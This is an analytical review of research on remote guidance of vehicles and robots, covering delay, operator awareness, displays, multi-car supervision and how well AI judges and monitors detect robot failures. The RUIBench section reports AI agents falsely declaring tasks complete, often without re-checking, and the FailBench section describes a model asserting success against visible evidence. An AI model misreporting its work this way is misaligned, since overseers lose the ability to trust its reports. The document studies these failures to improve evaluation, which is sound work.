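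The engineer Mica Endsley divided *situation awareness* into perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In her test, researchers pause a simulation, ask participants about all three, and compare the answers with what was actually happening. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used this test with people supervising several ground vehicles, pausing the simulation five times to ask about each vehicle.

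For *Where Am I?* (2004), Holly Yanco and Jill Drury watched emergency workers operate search-and-rescue robots. The workers spent much of their time trying to work out where the robot was and what was around it, and still sometimes lost track.

### How far things move during a delay

A car at 25 miles an hour travels 11.2 metres a second. If its video takes 300 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and a command takes 80 milliseconds to return, the car travels about 4.2 metres, roughly its own length, before even an instant reaction could take effect. If the driver needs one second to notice a hazard and press the brake, the car travels another 11.2 metres before it starts to slow.

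The network causes only part of the delay. The review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* also counts the time needed to capture, compress, decompress and display each image, and the time the vehicle takes to carry out a command. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test drive in which the steering delay was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds at worst, and describes its system as safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car covers about 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance as in the first example, because the speed is half as high and the delay twice as long.

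Even when the car is stopped, the people and vehicles around it keep moving during the delay. The table shows how far they travel at typical speeds.

| Road user | While the picture travels (300 ms) | Until a command arrives (380 ms) | In ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 3 mph | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 13 m |
| Cyclist at 12 mph | 1.6 m | 2.0 m | 54 m |
| Car at 35 mph | 4.7 m | 5.9 m | 156 m |

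The last column matters because people take far longer to understand a scene than a network takes to deliver it. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts for drivers in automated cars, cites earlier findings that drivers need 7 to 12 seconds to gain situation awareness after a request to take over, and up to 20 seconds to estimate the relative speeds of nearby traffic. Those drivers were in the car, so a remote guide, who has less information, may well need longer.

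An assistant watching live video sees a picture about 300 milliseconds old, but may base a decision on something they saw much earlier. Someone who checks the left lane, spends ten seconds studying an obstacle on the right and then tells the car to pull out to the left is relying on a view of the left lane from ten seconds ago. A faster network would barely help, so the assistant needs to look left again just before answering, or the car has to check the lane itself.

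### Driving with a delay

In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025), Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman had 29 students drive through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and cars to overtake. The car responded to their commands after 50 milliseconds in one condition and 150 milliseconds in another. A third condition combined the 150-millisecond delay with a *predictive display*, an overlay showing where the car would be by the time it responded.

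| | 50 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong turns | 3 | 5 | 2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the longer delay had no clear effect on completion times or workload. Musicant and colleagues conclude that people tolerate the delays typical of 4G and 5G networks. That is a fair conclusion about speed and effort, but the experiment was too small to show whether the delay is safe. Even if the true rate were nearly one crash in ten drives, there could be no crashes in 29 drives. The 150 milliseconds also covered the whole loop, which took 380 milliseconds in the example above.

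Longer delays clearly impair driving. In an earlier simulator experiment by Brudnak, which Musicant and colleagues summarize, a delay of 500 milliseconds reduced speed by 30 percent and increased deviation from the intended path by 148 percent. A predictive display offset much of both effects, but drivers were still about 10 percent slower and strayed about 60 percent further from the path than with no delay.

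The display that Musicant and colleagues tested predicts only the movement of the driver's own car. When the car stops, the overlay disappears because the car's predicted position is the same as its current one. On a real link, the screen would still show any pedestrians where they were a moment earlier.

People can partly adapt to a delay. Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2026), in *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays*, asked 40 drivers to keep a simulated car in the middle of a winding road. For half of the drivers, the steering always responded 230 milliseconds late. For the others, the delay changed every 400 milliseconds, between 130 and 330 milliseconds. The software held the speed at about 30 miles an hour so they could not compensate by slowing down. The drivers repeated the task in four weekly sessions.

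The drivers' position on the road improved with practice, and each week they started closer to their best performance. When the delay ended, they at first strayed about 0.2 metres further from the middle than they had before it began, because they were still steering to compensate for it. A remote driver who switches between vehicles with different delays might have similar trouble.

The varying delay was no harder to drive with than the constant one, which seems to contradict the Law Commission's warning about uneven delays. Beech and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people drove better with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds than with a varying one that averaged under 100 milliseconds. They suggest that the pattern of variation explains the difference. Their own delays varied evenly around a fixed average, which drivers could learn, while the earlier experiments used less regular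 patterns, some with occasional very long delays. A mobile network that is usually fast but sometimes stalls is more like the earlier experiments. Nobody has yet compared the patterns within one driving task.

### Trained drivers on real streets

Most participants in these studies were students with little or no experience of remote driving. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas who had completed a standard course. Hans works for Vay, which built the remote driving system. The trainees drove 14,292 kilometres on public roads while a safety driver sat in the car, ready to take over.

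Safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, about once every three and a half hours of driving. The mistakes included braking late for signs, failing to stop as a light turned red, reacting late to other road users and drifting out of the lane. Interventions became much less frequent over a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. A second paper on the same programme, Hans and Adamy's *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), reports that harsh braking, acceleration and steering also became less common with experience.

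Some of the improvement may be due to a change in which trainees were driving. All 25 contributed to the figures for the first 200 kilometres, but only 16 to those beyond 500. If the weaker drivers tended to leave, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. The intervention count excludes interventions caused by technical failures or other road users. The trainees drove only in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour.

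Trainees announced what they intended to do, and the safety driver could compare this with both the road and the car's movements, a check the remote driver lacked. Without someone in the car, a mistake the remote driver missed could continue until the car hit something or its software stopped it.

### Clear pictures and confident operators

Poor video can do more harm than delay, at least when nothing else is moving. One cause of poor video is *packet loss*, the share of data that never arrives, which makes the picture damaged or jerky. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, compared the effects of poor video and delay using a medical robot that pushes a thin wire through blood vessels. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students made 480 attempts to steer the wire through a transparent model while watching it on camera, under 15 network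 conditions.

| Network condition | Successful attempts | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Good connection, 15 ms delay each way | 30 of 32 | 0.56 |
| Same, with 300 ms delay each way | 30 of 32 | 0.84 |
| Same as first row, with 5% packet loss | 28 of 32 | 1.19 |
| Poor satellite link, with delay, loss and low capacity | 25 of 32 | 1.91 |

The delay did little harm to performance, probably because the model vessels stayed still and an operator could safely make a movement and then wait to see its result. A remote driver in traffic cannot safely do this, so the result is weak evidence of how much delay such a driver can tolerate.

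One network fault can also cause another. Chen and colleagues cut the link's capacity from 40 to 30 megabits a second, about the rate the video needed. The share of video packets lost rose from 0.01 to about 4.5 percent, although they had not changed the setting for packet loss. At 25 megabits a second, the video froze so badly in preliminary tests that they left that condition out.

The operators' confidence depended heavily on how good the picture looked. For each person, Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation between ratings of video quality and confidence across the conditions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It averaged 0.72 for clinicians and 0.74 for students, while the correlation between video quality and finishing quickly was only 0.18 for clinicians and 0.11 for students. With the 300-millisecond delay, typical confidence was still 6 out of 7. A delayed picture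 can look as sharp as a current one, so a guide's confidence is a poor check on whether the view is current.

The robot was in the same room as the operators, and two participants said they had listened to its motors to work out when it was responding, a cue that a distant operator would lack.

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) found a similar gap between opinion and performance in *Revisiting Direct Control*. They asked 18 people, mostly students, to drive a car-sized vehicle remotely around an obstacle course. Each person drove one lap with ordinary camera views, one with a raised view built from lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and one with both.

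| Average | Cameras | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Lap time (seconds) | 149 | 168 | 144 |
| Distance from the stop line (cm) | 45 | 28 | 27 |

Drivers clearly preferred the combined display and drove significantly faster with it than with lidar alone. According to the paper's abstract, the combined display "maximizes safety margins", but the number of collisions did not differ significantly between displays, and the average was slightly higher with the combined display than with cameras alone. The outliers that the researchers removed from the performance data may have included some of the worst driving. Drivers averaged more than one collision per lap with every display, on a course only about 40 metres long.

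### What to put on the screen

A remote guide may need more than video. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, collected 57 kinds of information, such as speed, tyre pressure and the planned route, from existing displays. They asked nine experts to rate each kind as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at each stage of a remote session. Five experts gave ratings for remote driving and four for remote assistance.

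The ratings for the two jobs were similar, though driving ratings averaged 0.22 points higher. Experts rated the car's steering angle and cabin sound as more important for driving, and the map and route as more important for assistance. Everyone considered video and speed necessary while the remote person was in charge. With so few experts, the differences may partly reflect their backgrounds. Wolf and Diermeyer suspect, for example, that more of the driving group worked in passenger transport.

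The four experts on assistance gave average ratings below 1 to information about the car's confidence in its decisions and to explanations of those decisions, so the researchers left both out of their design. Ratings from four people are weak evidence for that choice, and without this information an assistant may answer the car's question correctly but miss something else the car has misunderstood.

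Wolf and Diermeyer then tested their design online with 36 people, who guided a car about 50 metres through a neighbourhood by clicking on a series of photographs. One version of the screen always showed the same information, and the other showed less while the car was driving itself. With the second version, the average time fell from 77 to 65 seconds and the usability rating rose from 69 to 77 out of 100. However, everyone used the fuller version first, then repeated the route with the simpler one, so practice could explain both improvements. Clicks in the wrong place rose from 10 to 14, and a third of participants saw no difference between the versions.

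These participants also rated how useful each item was, and gave the displays of delay and network quality about 1 out of 2, while the experts had given them 1.5. The photographs arrived without delay and the connection never failed, so the participants had no reason to want a warning about either. Asking people what information they need works badly if the test never exposes them to the problem the information is for.

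### Guiding several cars at once

A company saves little by removing drivers from its cars if each car still needs its own remote guide. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how well one person can help up to four cars at the same time. Their 23 participants, with an average age of 24 and no experience of remote control, guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. They used three methods:

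- With *path planning*, the car proposed up to three paths and the participant chose one.
- With *waypoint guidance*, the participant clicked a series of points and the software joined them.
- With *trajectory guidance*, the participant drew the path by dragging the mouse.

With all three methods, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions. Each participant tried every method with one, two, three and four cars. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had 120 seconds to deal with them. The first row of the table gives the minimum number of inputs per car without zooming out, and the other rows give averages across all numbers of cars. The last row is an index of how far the cars strayed from the middle of a lane, so lower is better.

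| | Path planning | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Reported workload (out of 20) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Lane deviation | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Cars also spent the least time waiting with path planning. Participants missed more requests as the number of cars increased, most steeply with trajectory guidance. With four cars, they had an average of only 30 seconds for each. If they had needed the 7 to 12 seconds that drivers take to regain awareness, doing so once per car would have taken roughly a quarter to two fifths of that time. They probably needed less, because every car was in the same kind of roadworks. An assistant switching between cars that faced a school bus, a flooded street and a police officer's hand signals would have more to take in.

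Participants seem to have guided each car somewhat less accurately when they had more than one, though the size of the decline depends on the measure. One measure, lane deviation summed over all the cars, rose from 168 with one car to 686 with four, but per car it barely changed, from 168 to 171. The index in the table, which averages over the cars, rose from 100 with one car to between 117 and 134 with several.

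Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three cars may be suitable, and favour two because they say satisfaction was highest with that number. Their results don't support that preference. On the scale as they describe it, lower scores mean greater satisfaction, and the score was significantly higher with two cars than with one. The abstract also says that path planning led to lower satisfaction, although it had the best score of the three methods. The results for missed requests and waiting times are a better guide to staffing, but they come from alert young people in a session of about 80 minutes, not from staff near the end of a shift.

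A bigger limitation is that path planning always offered at least one good path. The experiment therefore measured how quickly people could choose a path, not whether they would notice when every suggestion was bad. Real cars need remote help when their software has trouble with a situation, which is also when its suggestions are most likely to be wrong. Colley and colleagues recommend keeping waypoint guidance as an alternative for such cases, but a guide hurrying between four cars may not realize that it is needed.

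### From driving a car to advising one

Colley and colleagues left delay out of their simulation. They argue that delay should matter less for remote assistance than for remote driving, because the car handles its own speed and braking. This is plausible for steering, since an assistant picks a path and the car makes the continual corrections. Findings about how far drivers drift from their lane with a delay of 150 or 500 milliseconds are therefore weak evidence of how delay affects assistants.

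The argument is weaker when the question is about other road users. A car that sends the operator a question about a cyclist may have failed to interpret the cyclist correctly, so its collision avoidance may be a poor safeguard if the operator's answer is out of date.

Assistants also start with less knowledge of the scene than the participants in the driving experiments, who had watched the road since the start of each run and knew what was behind them and how the traffic was moving. An assistant may connect to a car that has already stopped, without having seen how it got there. The time to catch up could matter more than any network delay, but the driving experiments did not measure it.

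Practice may also help assistants less than it helps drivers. The drivers in the experiment by Beech and colleagues could see the car drift almost as soon as they steered badly, and they used that error to improve. Remote assistants may never see the result of their advice. Employers could provide that feedback by reviewing recordings with staff, but Hans and Adamy's learning curve for drivers is not evidence that assistants without feedback improve at the same rate.

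Remote drivers and remote assistants also make different mistakes. Researchers can measure a driver's collisions and distance from the lane, but an assistant's most serious error may be a wrong answer to a factual question, such as whether a school bus's lights are flashing. Neither ROADS nor the online test by Wolf and Diermeyer asked participants such questions. To find out how often assistants answer incorrectly, researchers would need to show them recorded scenes with known answers, under realistic delays and time pressure.

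## Tests of judging whether a robot has done its task

Researchers have used recorded scenes with known answers to test how well a judge can tell whether a robot did what it was told. A remote guide often needs to know this. For example, a guide who asks a robot to fit a part needs to know whether it did so before giving the next instruction. The evidence may be video, sensor logs or the robot's own report. In most of these tests, the judge is an AI model or a simple program.

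A *false success* is a task that a robot, program or person records or reports as done when it was not. It can do more harm than an admitted failure, because nobody goes back to fix it. If the attempt becomes training data, the robot may learn to repeat the mistake. Similarly, rewarding a robot for looking successful can teach it to fake a grasp.

### Joint data and camera images

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, compared how well joint data and camera images expose false successes. In a simulator, two robot arms tried to transfer a cube or insert a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts would fail. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that had passed a crude check of the robot's own sensor readings. The simulator's record of the objects' true positions showed that 238 of the transfers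 and 159 of the insertions had failed.

Bedi trained one detector on the speeds of the twelve arm joints and another on the object's position and size in the final camera image. The table shows both detectors' results on 150 new attempts at each task.

| | Joint data | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer: false successes caught | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Cube transfer: real successes rejected | 2.5% | 1.3% |
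| Peg insertion: false successes caught | 64.6% | 93.8% |
| Peg insertion: real successes rejected | 18.6% | 1.0% |

The failed transfers changed the load on the arm, which altered its movements. A peg that stopped beside its socket had less effect on the joint data. The insertion figures correspond to 48 false successes among the 150 attempts. The joint-data detector judged 100 attempts successful, 17 of which had failed, while the camera detector judged 104 successful, 3 of which had failed. Someone with only the joint data could therefore cut the share of false successes from 32 percent to 17 percent.

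Joint data would probably reveal less on a real robot. The simulator added no sensor noise, and the speeds that separated successes from failures differed by only about one part in a thousand. Bedi expects real sensor noise to hide that difference. The program controlling the arms also used the peg's true position to steer towards it, so the arm movements contained information about the outcome that another controller's might not. The camera detector's task was easy too, because it could pick out the object by its colour in a clean, computer-generated image.

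### AI models that watch the video

Laboratories increasingly use general AI models to judge from a recording whether a robot's attempt at a task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Each model received the task instruction and either video or still images. The paper reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model identifies correctly, for which guessing scores 0.50.

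The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, which anyone can download, averaged 0.75. Newer and stronger models now exist and may do better. But the test left out many borderline attempts, such as those an operator had graded "suboptimal", so ordinary use may be harder.

Accuracy can be misleading when most of the attempts in a test have the same outcome. RoboFAC-7B, a model designed to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent, but about 80 percent of the attempts in that test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its verdict of "failure" was therefore only about 1.07 times as likely for a failure as for a success (its likelihood ratio), which makes it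 almost worthless as a check.

How well the models did depended mainly on what they needed to see. Some scores were above 0.90 when an object's movement showed whether the robot had done the task. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depended on precise contact between small parts. In a picture of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is in its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues looked informally at the errors and concluded that models usually noticed when the robot handled the wrong object, but more often missed a gripper that had closed on nothing, a grasp that slipped, or an object released in the wrong place.

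Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of 30 staged failures in household kitchens in the main test and 17 in a second run. Gemma recognised 22 and then 19. The exact rates are unreliable because there were so few videos and the results differed so much between runs, but both models accepted many failed attempts as successes.

One reason may be that models default to success when the evidence is unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning Gemma wrote before its answers. After a failed attempt to stack objects, Gemma wrote that there was no reason to believe the robot had failed. In another video, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In a third case, Gemma answered "success" although only one of its three camera views appeared to show grapes in the gripper and the other two showed them on the table.

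The researchers read only a small share of one model's errors and followed no fixed procedure, so nobody knows how common this pattern is. Not every model shows it, as RoboFAC-7B and one other specialised model were heavily biased towards answering "failure". Longer reasoning did not solve the problem for Gemma, whose reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

Cropping the picture raised Gemini's average score slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. A model first marked the region needed to answer the question, and Gemini then judged only that region. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The score on the assembly tasks was still only 0.591.

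Some of these limits would also apply to a person watching the same recording. If the gripper hides the peg, nobody can tell from that picture whether the peg is in its hole. A person might be much better at noticing an empty bowl or comparing three views of the same grapes, but FailBench scored only AI judges. Many of the correct answers it scored them against came from people who had recorded or supervised the attempts and could have seen things the cameras missed.

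### The agent's own claim

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents correctly judge when a task is done. Two agents, Claude Code using Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex using GPT-6 Astra, controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as copying a block house from a picture or inserting a graphics card. The agent had to decide when it was done, because reaching the goal did not end an attempt. A separate program recorded the true outcome but did not report it to the agent.

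| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended in a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |

These figures imply that about 70 percent of Claude Code's attempts succeeded and that it claimed completion after practically every success. It also claimed completion after 82.1 percent of its failures, so a claim was only about 1.2 times as likely after a success as after a failure. A guide who hears a claim should therefore raise their estimate of success from 70 percent to only 74 percent. For Codex, the ratio is about 1.4, and the estimate rises from 72 percent to 78 percent. The absence of a claim is much more informative, because practically every attempt without one had failed.

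The agents often already had images that showed the failure. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh AI judge only the final images that the agent had received. The judge recognised the failure behind 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9 percent of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent, but without the history of the attempt. Claude Code had made 69.7 percent of these claims without looking again first, and Codex 92.1 percent.

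A remote guide could use the same remedy by asking for a new picture and showing it to a judge who had not followed the attempt. How much this helps also depends on how often the judge rejects real successes. Suppose the judge rejects one in ten, and Claude Code claims success 100 times, 26 of them falsely. The judge would catch about 18 of the false claims and wrongly reject about 7 of the true ones. About 75 claims would pass, 8 of them false.

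Checking each action separately helped much less. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether each grasp and placement had worked. These checks agreed with human labels for 97.3 percent of grasps and 80.0 percent of placements. The table compares 60 attempts without the checks, 60 in which the agent learned of failed actions, and 60 in which the software also retried them.

| | No checks | Failures reported | Failures reported and retried |
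|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Failed attempts | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion | 14 (87.5%) | 13 (81.2%) | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentages in the last row fall, but the number of false claims hardly changes. The percentage in the last column is lower only because more attempts failed. Only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

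A robot can carry out every action properly and still fail the task, for instance by placing each block firmly but in the wrong part of the house. In one trial on a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them and wrongly declared the task complete. A guide who received only confirmation of each placement would not have known that the task had failed, but could have seen the problem in a sharp enough picture of the whole row. In one simulated task, a T-shirt folded 2 centimetres out of line was off by only about eight pixels in the main camera's image.

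### Errors in the answer key

All of these tests need a correct answer to compare with the judge's. In a simulator, that answer usually comes from a *success checker*, a short program that checks the positions of the robot and objects. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three robot benchmarks. An AI agent compared each instruction with the checker's code, looked for situations where the two might not match, and set them up in the simulator. A separate AI reviewer then used pictures of the scene to decide whether the checker was wrong.

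The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 of them the checker accepted work that did not satisfy the instruction, and in 21 it rejected work that did. One checker counted a bottle as shaken as soon as the robot had lifted it 3 centimetres. Another required an open command to the gripper but did not test whether the fingers had opened, so it accepted an object as placed on a stand while the robot still held it 21 centimetres above the stand. A third rejected a robot that had picked up two bottles as instructed, because the bottles were not in the centre of the table, which the instruction had not mentioned.

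Two people independently looked at the pictures and confirmed all 61 defects. They also examined 50 of the cases that the AI reviewer had rejected and found no further defects. This is good evidence that people can recognise such errors in well-chosen pictures, but weaker evidence that they would notice one unprompted, because these two people knew the checker's verdict and the cameras pointed at the relevant objects.

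Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and scored 17 sets of policy runs again. The repairs changed up to 9.1 percent of the verdicts on any one policy's runs. Success rates generally rose in one benchmark and fell in the other two, but the policies kept the same ranking in each. Success rates on individual tasks could change far more. One policy's rate at ringing a bell dropped from 95 to 20 percent, because the original checker had passed runs in which the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it.

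A physical robot may use a simple rule to decide when to report "task complete". For example, a robot placing an object on a stand might report completion once its software sends the command to open the gripper. That report confirms that the software sent the command, but not that the object is on the stand.

### Human viewers

For *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 326 people online and showed each a video of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in a bin. In some videos, the arm pushed the bottle without picking it up, froze for 15 seconds, or moved the wrong object. In others, it succeeded, sometimes after a failure.

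When asked whether the robot had put the bottle in the bin, 307 people, or 94 percent, gave the right answer. Most of the disagreement came from a video in which the robot put a reusable thermos in the bin and left the bottle on the table. The robot had succeeded according to 42 percent of the people who saw this video.

The 94 percent includes people who watched a success. Of the 326 viewers, 145 watched a failure. Even if all 19 wrong answers came from this group, 87 percent of them recognised the failure. That is much better than Gemini's 12 or 17 out of 30 on the staged kitchen failures, but the videos were different, and the failures people watched were mostly easy to see. Nobody had to judge whether a peg was fully in its hole, so the experiment does not show that people would do better than AI models on assembly tasks.

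The thermos result also suggests that people and AI models may miss different things, because the AI judges usually caught it when a robot picked up the wrong object. One video is weak evidence of a general difference, though, and some viewers may have thought a thermos was close enough to a bottle.

A missed error can also affect how carefully someone checks the next attempt. Before and after each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. Violette and colleagues combined these into a score from −5, for full confidence in the coin, to 5, for full confidence in the robot. The average score fell by 3.4 points after the robot failed to pick up the bottle, but was almost unchanged after it threw away the thermos. All participants then watched two successes, after which 95 percent bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. A guide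 who reacts the same way might check less carefully after a couple of successes, even if the original fault remains.

### Monitors that read the policy's internal features

Video does not show what the robot's software treats as true. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), Ahmed, Nag and colleagues tried to read this from the neural network that controls the robot. At every step, the network produces thousands of internal numbers, each mixing several kinds of information. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts these numbers into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

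Researchers named a feature, for example "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", if it was active almost only when that description was true. They then tested the names on new recordings. The monitor learned from earlier successes and failures which patterns of feature activity lead to failure. For example, it can raise an alarm if the policy is about to close the gripper while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is inactive. It can do this during an attempt, whereas the judges in FailBench assess only finished attempts.

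In simulation, with the robot policy π0.5, the monitor caught 99 percent of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of 88 successes. The results on a physical robot were less certain. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The best of several monitors that Ahmed and colleagues had fixed in advance caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successes. Its alarms typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. In a cup-stacking task, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm in 8 successes.

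These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because a different monitor was best on each task and the researchers could tell which only after seeing the results. The main version of the monitor did not do clearly better than chance on either task. One difficulty was that the operator ended failing attempts early, so the recordings contained only about two seconds of each failure.

A language model also wrote an explanation of each failure from the named features. It identified the right failure in only 3 of the 8 stove attempts that the researchers could score. Most often it confused a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had grasped but not placed, because features for holding the lid activated briefly even when the hand was empty. A monitor of this kind can reveal a policy's error about the state of the task, but it can also present that error to the guide as fact, so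 the guide still needs to see the hand to know whether it holds the lid.

### A stronger model as supervisor

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which a stronger AI model supervises a robot policy in simulated kitchens. The supervisor works much like a remote guide who usually assists and occasionally drives. By default, it checks three camera views after every eight seconds of robot motion. If the robot stops making progress or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. After two failed physical attempts at the same step, it can briefly take control of the robot.

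The researchers ran the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 200 scenes, first alone and then with either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol as supervisor. In a control run without a supervisor, the software repeated the original instruction at regular intervals.

| | Successes in the 115 scenes the policy solved alone | Successes in the 85 scenes it failed alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction repeated, no supervisor | 96 | 17 | 113 |
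| Supervised by GPT-6.1 Sol | 103 | 23 | 126 |
| Supervised by GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 37 | 141 |

With Astra, the success rate rose from 57.5 to 70.5 percent. The robot succeeded in 37 scenes where it had failed alone and failed in 11 where it had succeeded alone. Some of these changes would have happened without a supervisor, because the policy does not behave identically every time. The control run also succeeded in 15 of those 37 scenes and failed in all 11 of the others. The overall rise is still convincing, because the robot with Astra succeeded in 30 scenes where the control run failed and failed in only 2 where the control run succeeded.

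The supervisor probably caused some of the losses. It intervened in all 11. In three of them, its grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, so it could not try again. In another, it apparently told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. Noticing a problem was also not enough to solve it, since the supervisor intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both with and without supervision.

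The value of supervision depends on how good the robot already is. Astra rescued about 44 percent of failures and lost about 10 percent of successes. At those rates, supervising a robot that succeeds 95 times in 100 would rescue about two attempts and spoil about nine. Similarly, a human guide's habits could help a weak robot but hinder a good one. The loss rate can be lower, though. With four other policies, Shen and colleagues found that the supervised robots lost only one of 59 earlier successes.

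The experiment did not test whether the supervisor could recognise a finished task, a judgement the agents in RUIBench often got wrong, because the simulator ended each attempt as soon as its checker registered a success. The checkers came from RoboCasa365, in which the audit by Song and colleagues found 17 defects that let incomplete work pass. The supervised and unsupervised runs used the same checkers, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the 70.5 percent figure itself.

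An average attempt contained 57 seconds of simulated motion, but waiting for the supervisor's replies took 87 percent of the real running time. In a real kitchen, the food would keep cooking during those waits, and the supervisor's last picture of the pan would be out of date.

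## Records from robotaxis in service

Most of what the public knows about the people who advise robotaxis comes from one exchange of letters. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that run driverless cars or trucks. His office published the replies and its own findings at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies described jobs, shifts and delays, some in much more detail than others. None would disclose how often its vehicles need help.

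### Who advises the cars

Remote staff do different things at different companies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, employs specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania who can give a truck information or advice but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a truck's request, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls stops and sends remote staff a proposed plan, which they can approve or replace with another path. May Mobility's staff can approve a choice outside the vehicle's normally permitted behaviour.

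At Zoox, the staff can see what the car's software perceives and what it intends to do next. Remote guides often lack this information.

Tesla gives its remote operators the most control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and as a last resort drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and the software then limits the car to 10 miles an hour. Waymo's letter describes a narrower tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

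The companies also differ in how quickly information travels between the vehicle and its staff. These are the one-way delays that Markey's office published, in milliseconds:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | not given |
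| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

Senator Markey's office treats the wide range as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

Waymo's figures leave out the time it takes to assign a request, study the scene and enter an answer. The company puts the average total at "a matter of seconds". Moving all the work from the Philippines to the United States would save only about a tenth of a second in each direction.

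Markey's office also objects to Waymo's centres in the Philippines, where about half of the company's assistance staff work. Agents there must hold a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, and the office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an exam on US road rules. Waymo replies that it trains them in local US road rules and certifies every agent for each kind of request. Only staff in the United States handle the most complex work, such as responding to collisions.

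About 70 Waymo agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet that had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio is not comparable to the four vehicles that each participant in the ROADS experiment struggled with, because all the cars in the experiment needed help at once, while Waymo's agents take one request at a time from a common pool.

The number of staff is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 2,400 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 people working without a pause could answer 8,400 an hour, or about 3.5 per ride. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3.5 per ride.

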